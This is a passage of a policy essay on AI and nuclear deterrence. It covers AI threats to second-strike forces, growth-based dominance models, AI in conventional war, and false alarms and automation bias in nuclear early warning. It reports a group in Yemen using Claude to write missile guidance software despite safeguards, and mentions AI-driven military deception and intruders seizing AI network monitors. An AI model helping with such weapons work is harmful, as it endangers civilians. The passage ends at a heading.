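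An invention could also help a state hide its forces. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "fog of war machine", which would use AI to create elaborate deceptions. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts their view with that of Edward Geist, who argues that AI may make military deception more effective. A state could use such deception to protect its launchers from a first strike.

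Goldstein and Salib discuss a similar prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could find nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They think he could be right, but note that nuclear arsenals rely on fairly simple technology. The first warheads contained no computers, and missile guidance can work on principles engineers knew in the 1950s.

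They also argue that every country, including the winner of the AI race, will be in danger if deterrence looks likely to fail, because threatened states will take extreme risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some of these states to act before the leader's weapons are ready. They recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

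### What AI has shown by late 2026

The evidence is strongest for the part of Pimpale's premise about intellectual work. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Pimpale did not expect AI to complete multi-day software tasks independently until the early 2030s, so this part of the forecast may be too cautious.

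AI's progress in mathematics and software may not carry over to hardware at the same rate. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests almost immediately, which gives AI a fast way to learn from its mistakes, but someone has to build and fire a rocket motor to find out whether it works. Pruet and colleagues found that the case for a substantial acceleration in natural science is getting stronger, but that there are very few measurements of its size.

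Some people are already using AI to design weapons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers attempts to use Claude to develop conventional weapons. There were three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

*Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a group in Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance and control software. One copy of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The weapons the group was working on included a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic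 has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

This case partly supports each side of the argument. AI took over skilled work on a missile, even though the group lacked access to Anthropic's strongest models and the company's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests. But the group still had to test the rocket in flight, and simulation had not revealed the fault. One failed test by a small group is weak evidence about what a state could do with its own factories and test ranges.

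American arms production is better evidence about hardware, because the United States has leading AI companies, a huge defence budget and finished designs. American forces used about 1,200 Patriot interceptors in 39 days of war with Iran in 2026, according to JINSA (2026), a Washington think tank. FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026) notes that a single Boeing factory makes the seekers that guide these interceptors, and that it delivered only 650 to 700 in 2025. The war therefore used up nearly two years of seeker production at the 2025 rate.

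More money has not solved the problem quickly. The Pentagon has asked for more than $73 billion for missile programmes in 2027, compared with a previous peak of $29 billion, but solid rocket motors remain a bottleneck, according to a study described in ISS Tracker's *Missile production push runs into solid rocket motor bottleneck*. The Pentagon expects about 2,100 air and missile defence interceptors that year. Pimpale's constellation would require 20,000 to 33,000 a year, roughly 10 to 16 times as many, although they would be a different kind of interceptor. The head of American forces in the Pacific has warned that restocking Tomahawk cruise missiles could take until 2031, Seapower (2026) reports.

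AI may still be able to speed up production despite these delays. JINSA blames them partly on the government and industry's slowness to change how they do business, and Pimpale's forecast is for the mid-2030s. There are early signs of faster methods. Space Daily's *At a 140,000-square-foot plant in Long Beach* (2026) reports that a California plant uses AI agents to help make circuit boards for defence systems in weeks instead of years. *Defense startups raid auto and fracking sectors for parts* (Stone, 2026) reports that other companies are saving time and money without relying on AI, by using car chips and pipes made for fracking. But experts quoted in Defense One's *There’s no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (2026) do not expect cheaper missiles or faster production to end the shortage soon.

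## The view that growth and conventional strength matter more

A state that leads in AI may never need to defeat its rivals' nuclear weapons. Nuclear arsenals deter attacks, but growing richer or building better drones is not an attack. If AI made one country's economy many times larger than any other, its nuclear-armed rivals could still destroy its cities, but they would have no obvious reason to threaten to do so. Meanwhile, they would lose markets, allies and influence. People who hold this view can accept that invading a nuclear state is too dangerous. They think the leader could get most of what it wants without an invasion, so nuclear weapons only slow the shift in power.

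### From technology to power

Pruet and colleagues write that general-purpose technologies and long-run changes in economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Clockmakers developed the marine chronometer for commercial shipping, so that sailors could work out their longitude, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Steamships and quinine later extended the reach of European armies. These examples all predate nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about what a technological lead can do against a state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

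The same paper describes three pathways through which AI could affect relations between states. AI could change how well states can use or deter force, which resources national power depends on, and how well states understand their rivals. The force pathway includes conventional and nuclear weapons, and the resource pathway is close to the growth channel. Better understanding of rivals would affect every channel, because AI might uncover secrets without a spy. For example, it might infer a cabinet's war plans from patterns in public behaviour, or rediscover a classified weapons technique from physics alone.

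Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing power would make scientific discoveries fast enough to gain a decisive advantage. If important abilities require far more computing than anyone has yet bought, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and other countries would risk becoming militarily irrelevant. If those abilities turn out to need little computing, small groups could develop dangerous weapons.

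An advantage in computing might also make little difference for years and then suddenly matter a great deal. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning, where a move can look attractive until its consequences appear many steps later. If the trouble appears at step 12, a planner that can look only ten steps ahead will miss it, while one that can look 14 steps ahead can lead an opponent into it.

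Jeffrey Ding puts less weight on which country reaches the frontier first. In his account of the industrial revolutions, Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools through many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them. By analogy, the country with the best AI model could gain less than a country whose factories, hospitals and ministries make good use of a slightly worse one. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a similar point about armed forces to Pruet and colleagues, comparing a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

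Ding's theory supports the view that growth matters most, but it also implies that growth would take decades to change the balance of power. Nuclear-armed rivals could use that time to copy the technology and protect their arsenals.

### How far one economy could pull ahead

Small differences in growth add up slowly and large ones add up very fast. For two economies that start out equal:

size of leader relative to rival = [(1 + leader's growth rate) ÷ (1 + rival's growth rate)]^years

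If two rival economies start at the same size and one grows at 20 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent, the first is about 4.6 times as large after ten years. The table shows other cases, with the slower economy always growing at 3 per cent.

| Leader's annual growth | Leader's relative size after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 6% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.7 |
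| 20% | 4.6 | 21 |
| 30% | 10 | 105 |

A rival would be under severe strain in an arms race against an economy 4.6 times the size of its own. If the leader spent 3 per cent of its output on its armed forces, the rival would have to spend about 14 per cent to match it. But the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that lead has not overcome Russia's nuclear deterrent. If two economies started out equal and one grew at 20 per cent a year and the other at 3 per cent, they would take almost 18 years to reach that ratio. The growth argument therefore depends on a lead that lasts for decades, or on growth even faster than 20 per cent.

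Estimates of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. Output in most countries has grown by a little over 2 per cent a year, doubling roughly every 30 years. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed this up significantly, as Davidson (2025) acknowledges in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. But Pruet and colleagues cite a model by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. That is growth of about 26 per cent a year. Epoch has found that the computing used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold each year, and at that pace a 2,500-fold increase would take about five years.

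Nobody knows whether a training run of that size would be enough. The estimate is also for the whole world, and if every country doubled its output in three years, no country would gain on any other. The effect on the balance of power depends on how much of the extra growth stays with the leader.

Davidson explains how a lead could widen by itself. Economies have mostly grown exponentially, at fairly steady rates, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. With AGI and capable robots, a country could turn its output directly into more workers, which would produce more output and therefore still more workers. The larger economy would then also grow faster. Davidson models this with a simple equation:

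output after t years = starting output ÷ (1 − k × starting output × t)

The constant k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 100 and grows at 5 per cent a year, while its rival starts with 80 and grows at 4 per cent. The leader is 1.25 times as large at first, twice as large after 15 years and six times as large after 19. (In year 20 the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it can describe only the period before physical limits slow growth down.)

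This result assumes that the two countries neither trade nor learn from each other. If they trade, the larger trading bloc grows faster, so a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has only about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The American share could not rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would have about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

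The more serious objection is that rivals could copy the leading country's technology by hacking, spying or taking robots apart, all of which are hard to prevent. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German manufacturer, for example, could use American AI to build better robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

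One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* is that people leak, spy and copy at human speed, so if the leader makes progress at 100 times the normal rate, its rivals will not steal ideas 100 times faster. This is convincing for designs that rivals have to learn about through people, but less so if the rivals also have capable AI, which could speed up their hacking and reverse engineering.

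*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), tested how often an early lead lasts. Its model tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Sytsma ran about 4,000 simulations with settings drawn at random from wide ranges. The follower caught up in roughly a fifth of them. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

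These percentages are not probabilities. Self-improving AI was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and the range Sytsma chose for the self-improvement setting made the technology gap self-reinforcing in more than 60 per cent of the draws. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can do any work a person can. The model's result on what a follower can do is more useful. A follower that waited until the leader was five times richer, and then took strong measures against the leader's access to chips and ability to expand, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-improving AI but only 12 per cent of the cases with it.

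Sytsma warns that economic dominance does not imply an ability to compel others by force. Davidson sets aside the question of whether other countries would intervene militarily to stop one country from pulling ahead. Their work therefore supports only part of the argument, because it shows how an AI leader could become far richer than its rivals but not how it could use that wealth to control a state with nuclear weapons.

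### What AI is changing in conventional war

A country could spend the wealth on better conventional forces. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, examines what would happen in four competitions if human brainpower were no longer scarce: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

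They expect AI to favour quantity. Their reasoning uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the First World War:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives RAND's figures for how numbers can offset quality. In 1945 the German Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang, which the researchers treat as close to the largest possible advantage in quality over a capable enemy. Three times as many Mustangs would cancel that advantage, because the calculation multiplies lethality by the square of the number of aircraft. If 300 jets with the same ninefold advantage fight 950 simple drones, the jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

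A large enough force has always been able to beat a better one in this model, but it used to cost more. The RAND researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that price, 950 drones cost about as much as 200 J-20s. Robotic aircraft need no pilots, life support or constant training flights, and an air force could keep them in storage like missiles.

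The square law assumes that every aircraft can reach the fight and shoot at any enemy, which may not hold for drones that an enemy can jam. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that both sides used drones heavily but that people still piloted most of them remotely. These drones are useless without their radio links, so both armies had turned to jamming. Milley and Schmidt (2024) wrote in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* that AI was already helping Ukrainian drones and their operators avoid obstacles and identify possible targets. Up to that point, the war was better evidence for the value of cheap hardware in large numbers than for that of autonomous swarms.

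It is less clear whether AI helps the side that hides or the side that searches. Viktor Taran, who heads a Ukrainian training centre for drone operators, writes that drones and satellites have made it nearly impossible to conceal troop movements. The RAND researchers expect hiders to recover using "fog of war machines", a term that an earlier article on the defence website War on the Rocks used for software that plans deception automatically. It would direct swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic and time troop movements for moments when no satellite is overhead. The researchers also argue that more computing power cannot guarantee searchers an answer in time, because combining data from many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard", meaning that nobody knows a method that is always fast. However, this applies to the worst cases, and software often finds good approximate answers to NP-hard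 problems.

American officials quoted in Tucker (2026), *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, already see more deception. They call the information environment "much less transparent" than it used to be and expect AI to make it worse. This is compatible with Taran's experience, because an army that can't hide a column of trucks near the front may still be able to flood its enemy with false reports about where the column is going.

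AI has had a more visible effect on command. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System targeting platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 American war with Iran. That was more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. In August, NATO announced that its own version of Maven was fully operational (*Strategy and AI, Part I*, Military Strategy Magazine, 2026).

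Faster targeting did not remove the other limits on the campaign. The same war used up interceptors much faster than American factories could replace them. The RAND researchers also do not expect AI to concentrate all decisions in one headquarters, because commanders and local units will each know things the other does not, however good their software. The researchers therefore expect armed forces to keep the present compromise, known as mission command, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. CSIS's report on AI agents in command, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, gives a further reason to avoid concentration. China plans to disrupt American decision-making with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes, and a large central staff is an easy target.

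In cyber conflict, attackers now have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. The RAND researchers think AI could eventually reverse this by writing software with far fewer flaws. But AI systems would also become targets, and an intruder who took over the AI monitoring a network would control the network's defences. Pruet and colleagues use cyber operations as an example of "spiky" AI, meaning AI that is extraordinarily capable in a few areas. A state could therefore gain a sudden advantage in cyber operations while its other forces improved only gradually.

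Having the best AI does not guarantee a state victory. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers think the advantage may go to the side that reorganises its forces best, even if its rival has better algorithms. Kane and Chaudhry also think that how broadly a military adopts a technology matters more than who fields it first, and they are not confident about adoption in the United States. The Pentagon requires its offices to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, but it missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its main AI projects.

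If quantity matters more, so does industrial capacity. SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025), a report from an American think tank on technology and competition, describes drones and the industry behind them as a "true measure of one's strategic depth". This ties conventional strength closely to the growth channel and means an AI leader with weak industry could lose ground to a rival with worse AI but more factories.

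### Two ways round a nuclear deterrent

Wealth and robots can weaken a nuclear state only if the leading state can use them without provoking nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests two ways to do this: salami-slicing, in which each demand is too small to provoke a nuclear response, and outgrowing the rival until it weakens politically.

Conventional superiority would make small demands more effective. The leading state could occupy a disputed reef or enforce a blockade with drones, leaving its rival to choose between backing down and starting a war it would probably lose. The leading state's public might barely object, since few of its soldiers would die. Experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues warned that AI could make war politically easier in this way and normalise "riskless warfare".

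The essay's main example is less persuasive. In it, the United States presses for Taiwan's independence by gradually building up overwhelming conventional forces, while propaganda convinces the Chinese elite that a war would be unwinnable and humiliating. China's government treats Taiwan as a vital interest, so this is one of the demands most likely to lead it to use nuclear weapons. Small demands are safer for the leading country in disputes over trade, technical standards or influence in other countries, where a nuclear threat would not be credible.

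Delaney points out that the United States could also advance its AI project in small steps, adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs so slowly that China never saw a clear moment to intervene. But the lack of a clear line can also restrain the country in the lead. NATO, for example, has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before an ally shot it down, and Delaney thinks this uncertainty makes Russia more careful.

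A state can outlast a rival without making any demands of it. The United States never defeated the Soviet Union in war, but its larger economy let it sustain an arms race that the Soviet Union could not afford, and according to the essay, this pressure was one cause of the Soviet collapse. A fast-growing leader might prefer this approach even if it could win a confrontation. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets a state win any confrontation from one that lets it win while losing almost nothing. A state with only the first might decide that its resources were better invested in further growth than used in a confrontation.

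The essay reaches different verdicts for different nuclear states, assuming that the United States gains a large lead in AI.

| Rival | Could the United States overcome its deterrent? | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| China | Probably not | It has its own AI industry, so it could automate its factories, resist AI propaganda and keep improving its nuclear forces |
| Russia | In the long run, perhaps | It has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete |
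| Smaller nuclear states | More easily | They have fewer warheads and less varied forces, and most depend more on other countries for trade and supplies |

These verdicts depend on how much time states have to adapt to new technology. Intercontinental missiles, multiple warheads and hydrogen bombs arrived separately and slowly enough for each side to adapt. If the United States had suddenly had a modern missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines in service, it would have been tempted to strike first. A deterrent gives its owner time to respond to the next invention. China could use that time to develop better AI and more secure weapons. A state without AI could not use the time well and, according to the essay, would eventually fall to a combination of better technology and economic exhaustion.

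The conclusion about Russia depends heavily on whether China supplies it with AI models and chips, which China might do to avoid facing the United States alone. The conclusion about smaller states is too general. Britain and France are American allies, and a British submarine at sea is a harder target than most of the missiles in larger arsenals. India has an economy large enough to develop or buy capable AI.

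The Soviet example also fits the opposing view. The Soviet state collapsed, but Russia kept its arsenal, and its nuclear weapons still protect it from a much richer United States. North Korea has kept its government and its weapons through decades of poverty and sanctions. A basic deterrent costs little relative to a national economy, so a state can fall very far behind before it has to give one up. A nuclear state that is outlasted by its rival may lose allies, provinces or its form of government and still not be safe to attack. If it collapses politically, it might also lose control of some of its warheads.

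Growth could do more if the leading state spent some of it on missile defence, because a rich state can afford to spend more on interceptors than its rival spends on missiles. If the American economy began 15 times larger than Russia's and grew at 20 per cent a year against Russia's 3 per cent, it would be almost 70 times larger after ten years. If that wealth paid for effective missile defences, growth would matter because it had overcome nuclear deterrence, and the dispute would again be about whether an attacker can find the weapons and stop the retaliation.

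Automation might also make governments less afraid of nuclear retaliation. In the discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author suggests that leaders who no longer need their citizens to run the economy or fight wars could become more willing to put them at risk. Losing several cities has counted as unacceptable damage partly because a modern state depends on the people in them. During a crisis, a leader who was safe in a bunker and whose factories and armed forces ran without people might take risks that governments have so far avoided, even if the rival's arsenal were just as secure as before.

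## The view that mistakes in warning and command are the greater danger

The views described so far are about what a state could do deliberately with better AI. A nuclear war could also begin because a government wrongly believed that its enemy had already started one. More than 2,000 warheads are on high alert, so one serious misjudgement in Washington or Moscow could start a war. AI could contribute to that misjudgement even if it didn't help find submarines or make any country richer.

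In the AI Frontiers essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the author expects no government to let a machine decide to launch, but thinks AI may already be raising the risk that people will start a war. The essay gives three reasons: arms racing, miscalculation and the speed at which machines act.

This view rests on weaker assumptions than the view that AI could break deterrence. To make a disarming first strike possible, AI would have to work extremely well in many places at once against an enemy trying to defeat it, whereas a single failure at a tense moment, even in fairly ordinary software, could cause an accident. Weapons that can survive an attack reduce the danger, but the United States and Russia both keep the option of launching on warning.

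### What people caught in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Screens at other American command centres showed the same attack. Missile crews went on alert and fighters took off. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found that they had detected nothing, and within minutes concluded the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system.

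On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Relations were tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

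In each case, people had evidence that did not come from the system raising the alarm. The American officers could look at data from other sensors, and Petrov had a general idea of how a nuclear war would start. Critics of AI in nuclear command fear losing this kind of independent check.

But two cases cannot show how reliable people are. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have stopped the response even if he had believed the alarm. Human error probably caused the 1979 alarm, and a simple program that compared the screens with the raw sensor data could have exposed it.

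### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. The probability that a given alarm is real is:

probability of a real attack = (a × d) ÷ (a × d + f)

Here a is the daily chance of an attack, d is the share of attacks that the system detects, and f is the daily chance of a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a is one in a million, d is 99 per cent, and f is one in 10,000, which means about one false alarm every 27 years. Over a million days there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms, so any given alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

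| Case | Daily chance of attack | Share of attacks detected | Days per false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 10,000 | 1% |
| Perfect detection | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 100,000 | 9% |
| Starting case in a severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 10,000 | 91% |

The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms and barely on better detection. Yet even after a tenfold reduction in false alarms, about ten alarms in eleven would be false. The last row shows why crises are so dangerous. The equipment is no worse, but an officer who believes that war is close has good reason to take the same alarm seriously, and a false alarm would look exactly like a true one.

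A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Suppose a ground radar confirms 99 per cent of real attacks but only one in 1,000 of the satellite's false alarms. An alarm from both then has about a 91 per cent chance of being real, even in peacetime. But suppose the same AI model interprets both sets of data, and a flaw in it makes the radar appear to confirm half of the false alarms. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real then falls to about 2 per cent. The officers would still see two sensors in agreement, so they might not realise that the radar was adding little protection.

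Nobody could prove in advance that a new system had reached the better false-alarm rate. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur less than once in 100,000 days, engineers would need about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, of operation without one. They can run the software on recorded and simulated data much faster than that, but a simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of, and the designers of the Soviet system had not allowed for the reflection that caused its false alarm in 1983.

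### From a wrong answer to a wrong decision

A false alarm matters only if people believe it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could make them more likely to believe it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects this bias to be worse when people are short of time and under extreme stress (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan, 2025).

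Automation bias could cancel the benefit of a better warning system, because officers who had never seen the system make a mistake would probably check it less carefully. Suppose there is now one false alarm every 10,000 days and officers catch 99 per cent of them. One false alarm would then get past the officers every million days. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer but officers caught only 90 per cent, the rate would be the same. If they caught 95 per cent, it would halve. Nobody knows how much less carefully officers would check, but experiments have begun to measure this in other military tasks.

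Some errors could reach a leader without passing through the warning system. Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a huge number of other sensors and networks feed into nuclear decisions. A program might identify vehicles in satellite photographs for a conventional headquarters, or an analyst might use a language model to condense a day's intelligence. If the program or the model makes a mistake, it could end up in a briefing for the president, and the people in the room might not know that AI had played a part.

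A summary can also mislead without containing an obvious falsehood. Suppose image-recognition software examines a photograph and finds a 60 per cent chance that some trucks leaving a Russian base are missile launchers. One summary calls them "probable launchers", and a second, based on the first, omits "probable". Another system counts the two summaries as separate reports. The president then hears that two sources agree, although both summaries came from the same uncertain photograph.

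Shanahan considered the language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have become much more capable since then, so that assessment is weak evidence of how often they make mistakes now. But a more reliable model's remaining mistakes could be harder to catch, because readers would have less reason to check the original reports.

AI could also shorten the time for a decision. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, warns that faster processing encourages a faster pace of operations, which could leave people too little time to examine decisions or the plans behind them. Software might also give a president a short menu of nuclear and conventional responses. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*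 (2026) adds that such a menu could leave out more creative ways of ending the crisis. The president would still choose, but the menu might not include waiting or calling the other leader.

A state's fear of losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack adds to this pressure, even when the fear is mistaken. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that AI can cause instability by making retaliation less credible, even if the state could still retaliate. A government could therefore take dangerous precautions while its mobile launchers were still well hidden.

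### When two automated systems react to each other

Each side's software could work as intended and still help produce a crisis. Suppose an American system recommends dispersing bombers when it detects unusual activity at Russian missile bases, and a Russian system recommends moving missiles when it detects American bombers dispersing. A routine exercise by either side could then set off a series of responses. If people take six hours to assess each move, ten moves take two and a half days, and diplomats have time to ask what is happening. The same ten moves would take an hour if software cut each assessment to six minutes and officers approved its recommendations.

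Financial markets offer an example of automated systems reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped drive American share indices down by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. An automatic rule at a Chicago futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Rival armed forces have no equivalent authority that can impose a pause. But they move much more slowly than share prices, because aircraft need fuel and crews need orders, so people have more chances to intervene.

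Conventional weapons could also lead to nuclear use. The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons with AI-generated target lists might hit sites connected with an enemy's nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. India's strikes on Pakistani bases in 2025 show that states already take this risk without autonomous weapons. Kimball sees a related danger in the Pentagon's plan to integrate its conventional and nuclear command systems, because an enemy's cyberattack on one might look like preparation for a nuclear strike on the other.

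### The case for AI in early warning

The same technology could prevent some of these accidents. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes several ways it could do so. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce the number of false missile tracks that the US Space Force receives. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other software could look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Agahi thinks this would be especially valuable because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

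AI might also give leaders more time to decide. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists expects it to do so by processing satellite, radar and intelligence data faster. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the warning system needs 10 to detect and assess it, and sending and carrying out an order takes 12. The leader has eight minutes. If AI saved three minutes of assessment, the leader would have 11, over a third more.

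How much time AI could save depends on what causes the delay. Software can analyse data more quickly, but it cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any sooner. For a leader to have longer to decide, the armed forces would also have to leave the extra minutes for that decision instead of using them to launch earlier. This is partly a policy choice, and a commander who values "decision advantage", the Pentagon's term for deciding faster than an enemy, may want to use the time differently from an arms-control expert.

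*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, is broadly favourable, identifying benefits in planning, predictive maintenance and "surety" (the safety, security and reliability of the weapons), provided that people keep making the critical judgements. Some Chinese experts also see advantages. The Tsinghua report that raised concerns about retaliation also argued that better reconnaissance could give governments more credible information about rivals they do not trust.

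Agahi points out that this case is limited because recognising a launch is easier than understanding it. A rocket might be part of a satellite launch, a test or an attack, and telling them apart can require knowledge of the political situation. A system trained on past launches has no examples of a nuclear attack to learn from. Petrov had never seen one either, but he could consider what an American government would be trying to achieve with five missiles.

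Errors in conventional war show how much harm weak checks on intelligence can cause. American forces used AI to identify targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them. The strike is a weaker example of a danger specific to AI, since armed forces have also bombed schools and hospitals by mistake using intelligence prepared by people.

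The argument for AI is strongest where AI adds a check without removing an existing one. A program that warns officers about a failing sensor would rarely do harm, even if it missed some faults. Using AI to merge all the sensor data into a single high-confidence assessment could do more good on an ordinary day, but it could also hide the kind of disagreement between sensors that exposed the 1979 error.

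### What states have put into these systems

Public evidence about AI in nuclear command is thin, and some of it appears contradictory. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications or formal nuclear decision-making. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was now "integral" to its mission and helped interpret vast streams of data. Both statements can be correct, because Strategic Command does a lot of planning and analysis outside the systems that carry warnings and orders.

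*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) updates the two analysts' 2024 article, which argued that AI in nuclear command would bring both opportunities and risks. They now think nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. One exception is cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where the United States is already introducing AI. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also announced plans in September 2026 for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other data to identify missile threats.

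*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, collects information about three nuclear states from official documents, technical journals and press reports. The following table combines its findings with the evidence above and public information about Russia.

| State | Reported uses of AI | Main uncertainty |
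|---|---|---|
| United States | Diagnostics, maintenance, stockpile management, cybersecurity and data analysis; software to filter missile tracks in development | How far AI-generated analysis influences nuclear plans and briefings |
| China | Radars, early-warning aircraft and other platforms, missile guidance, and bombers | Where AI enters its command system, about which it publishes very little |
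| India | Missile production and the management of warships, including nuclear vessels | Whether it uses AI in nuclear command at all |
| Russia | Few public details; it has the older automatic system Perimeter and is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone | How much either system relies on AI, and how much control people keep |

These lists show interest in AI more than danger. Software that predicts when a bomber will need a new part is unlikely to start a war. Poseidon raises a more direct concern, because a drone on a long underwater journey may be hard to contact. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation, judged that fully autonomous nuclear weapons were highly risky, partly because the technology was too immature to identify objects or navigate reliably. It also advised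 states to avoid using AI to automate retaliation.

The pressure to adopt AI is growing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June memorandum directing national-security agencies to adopt AI faster while ensuring that their systems are controllable and that someone is accountable for them. Shanahan expects AI to enter NC3 over the next decade and considers its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". If he is right, the mechanisms that work through conventional intelligence and planning are the most immediate.

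### What states have promised

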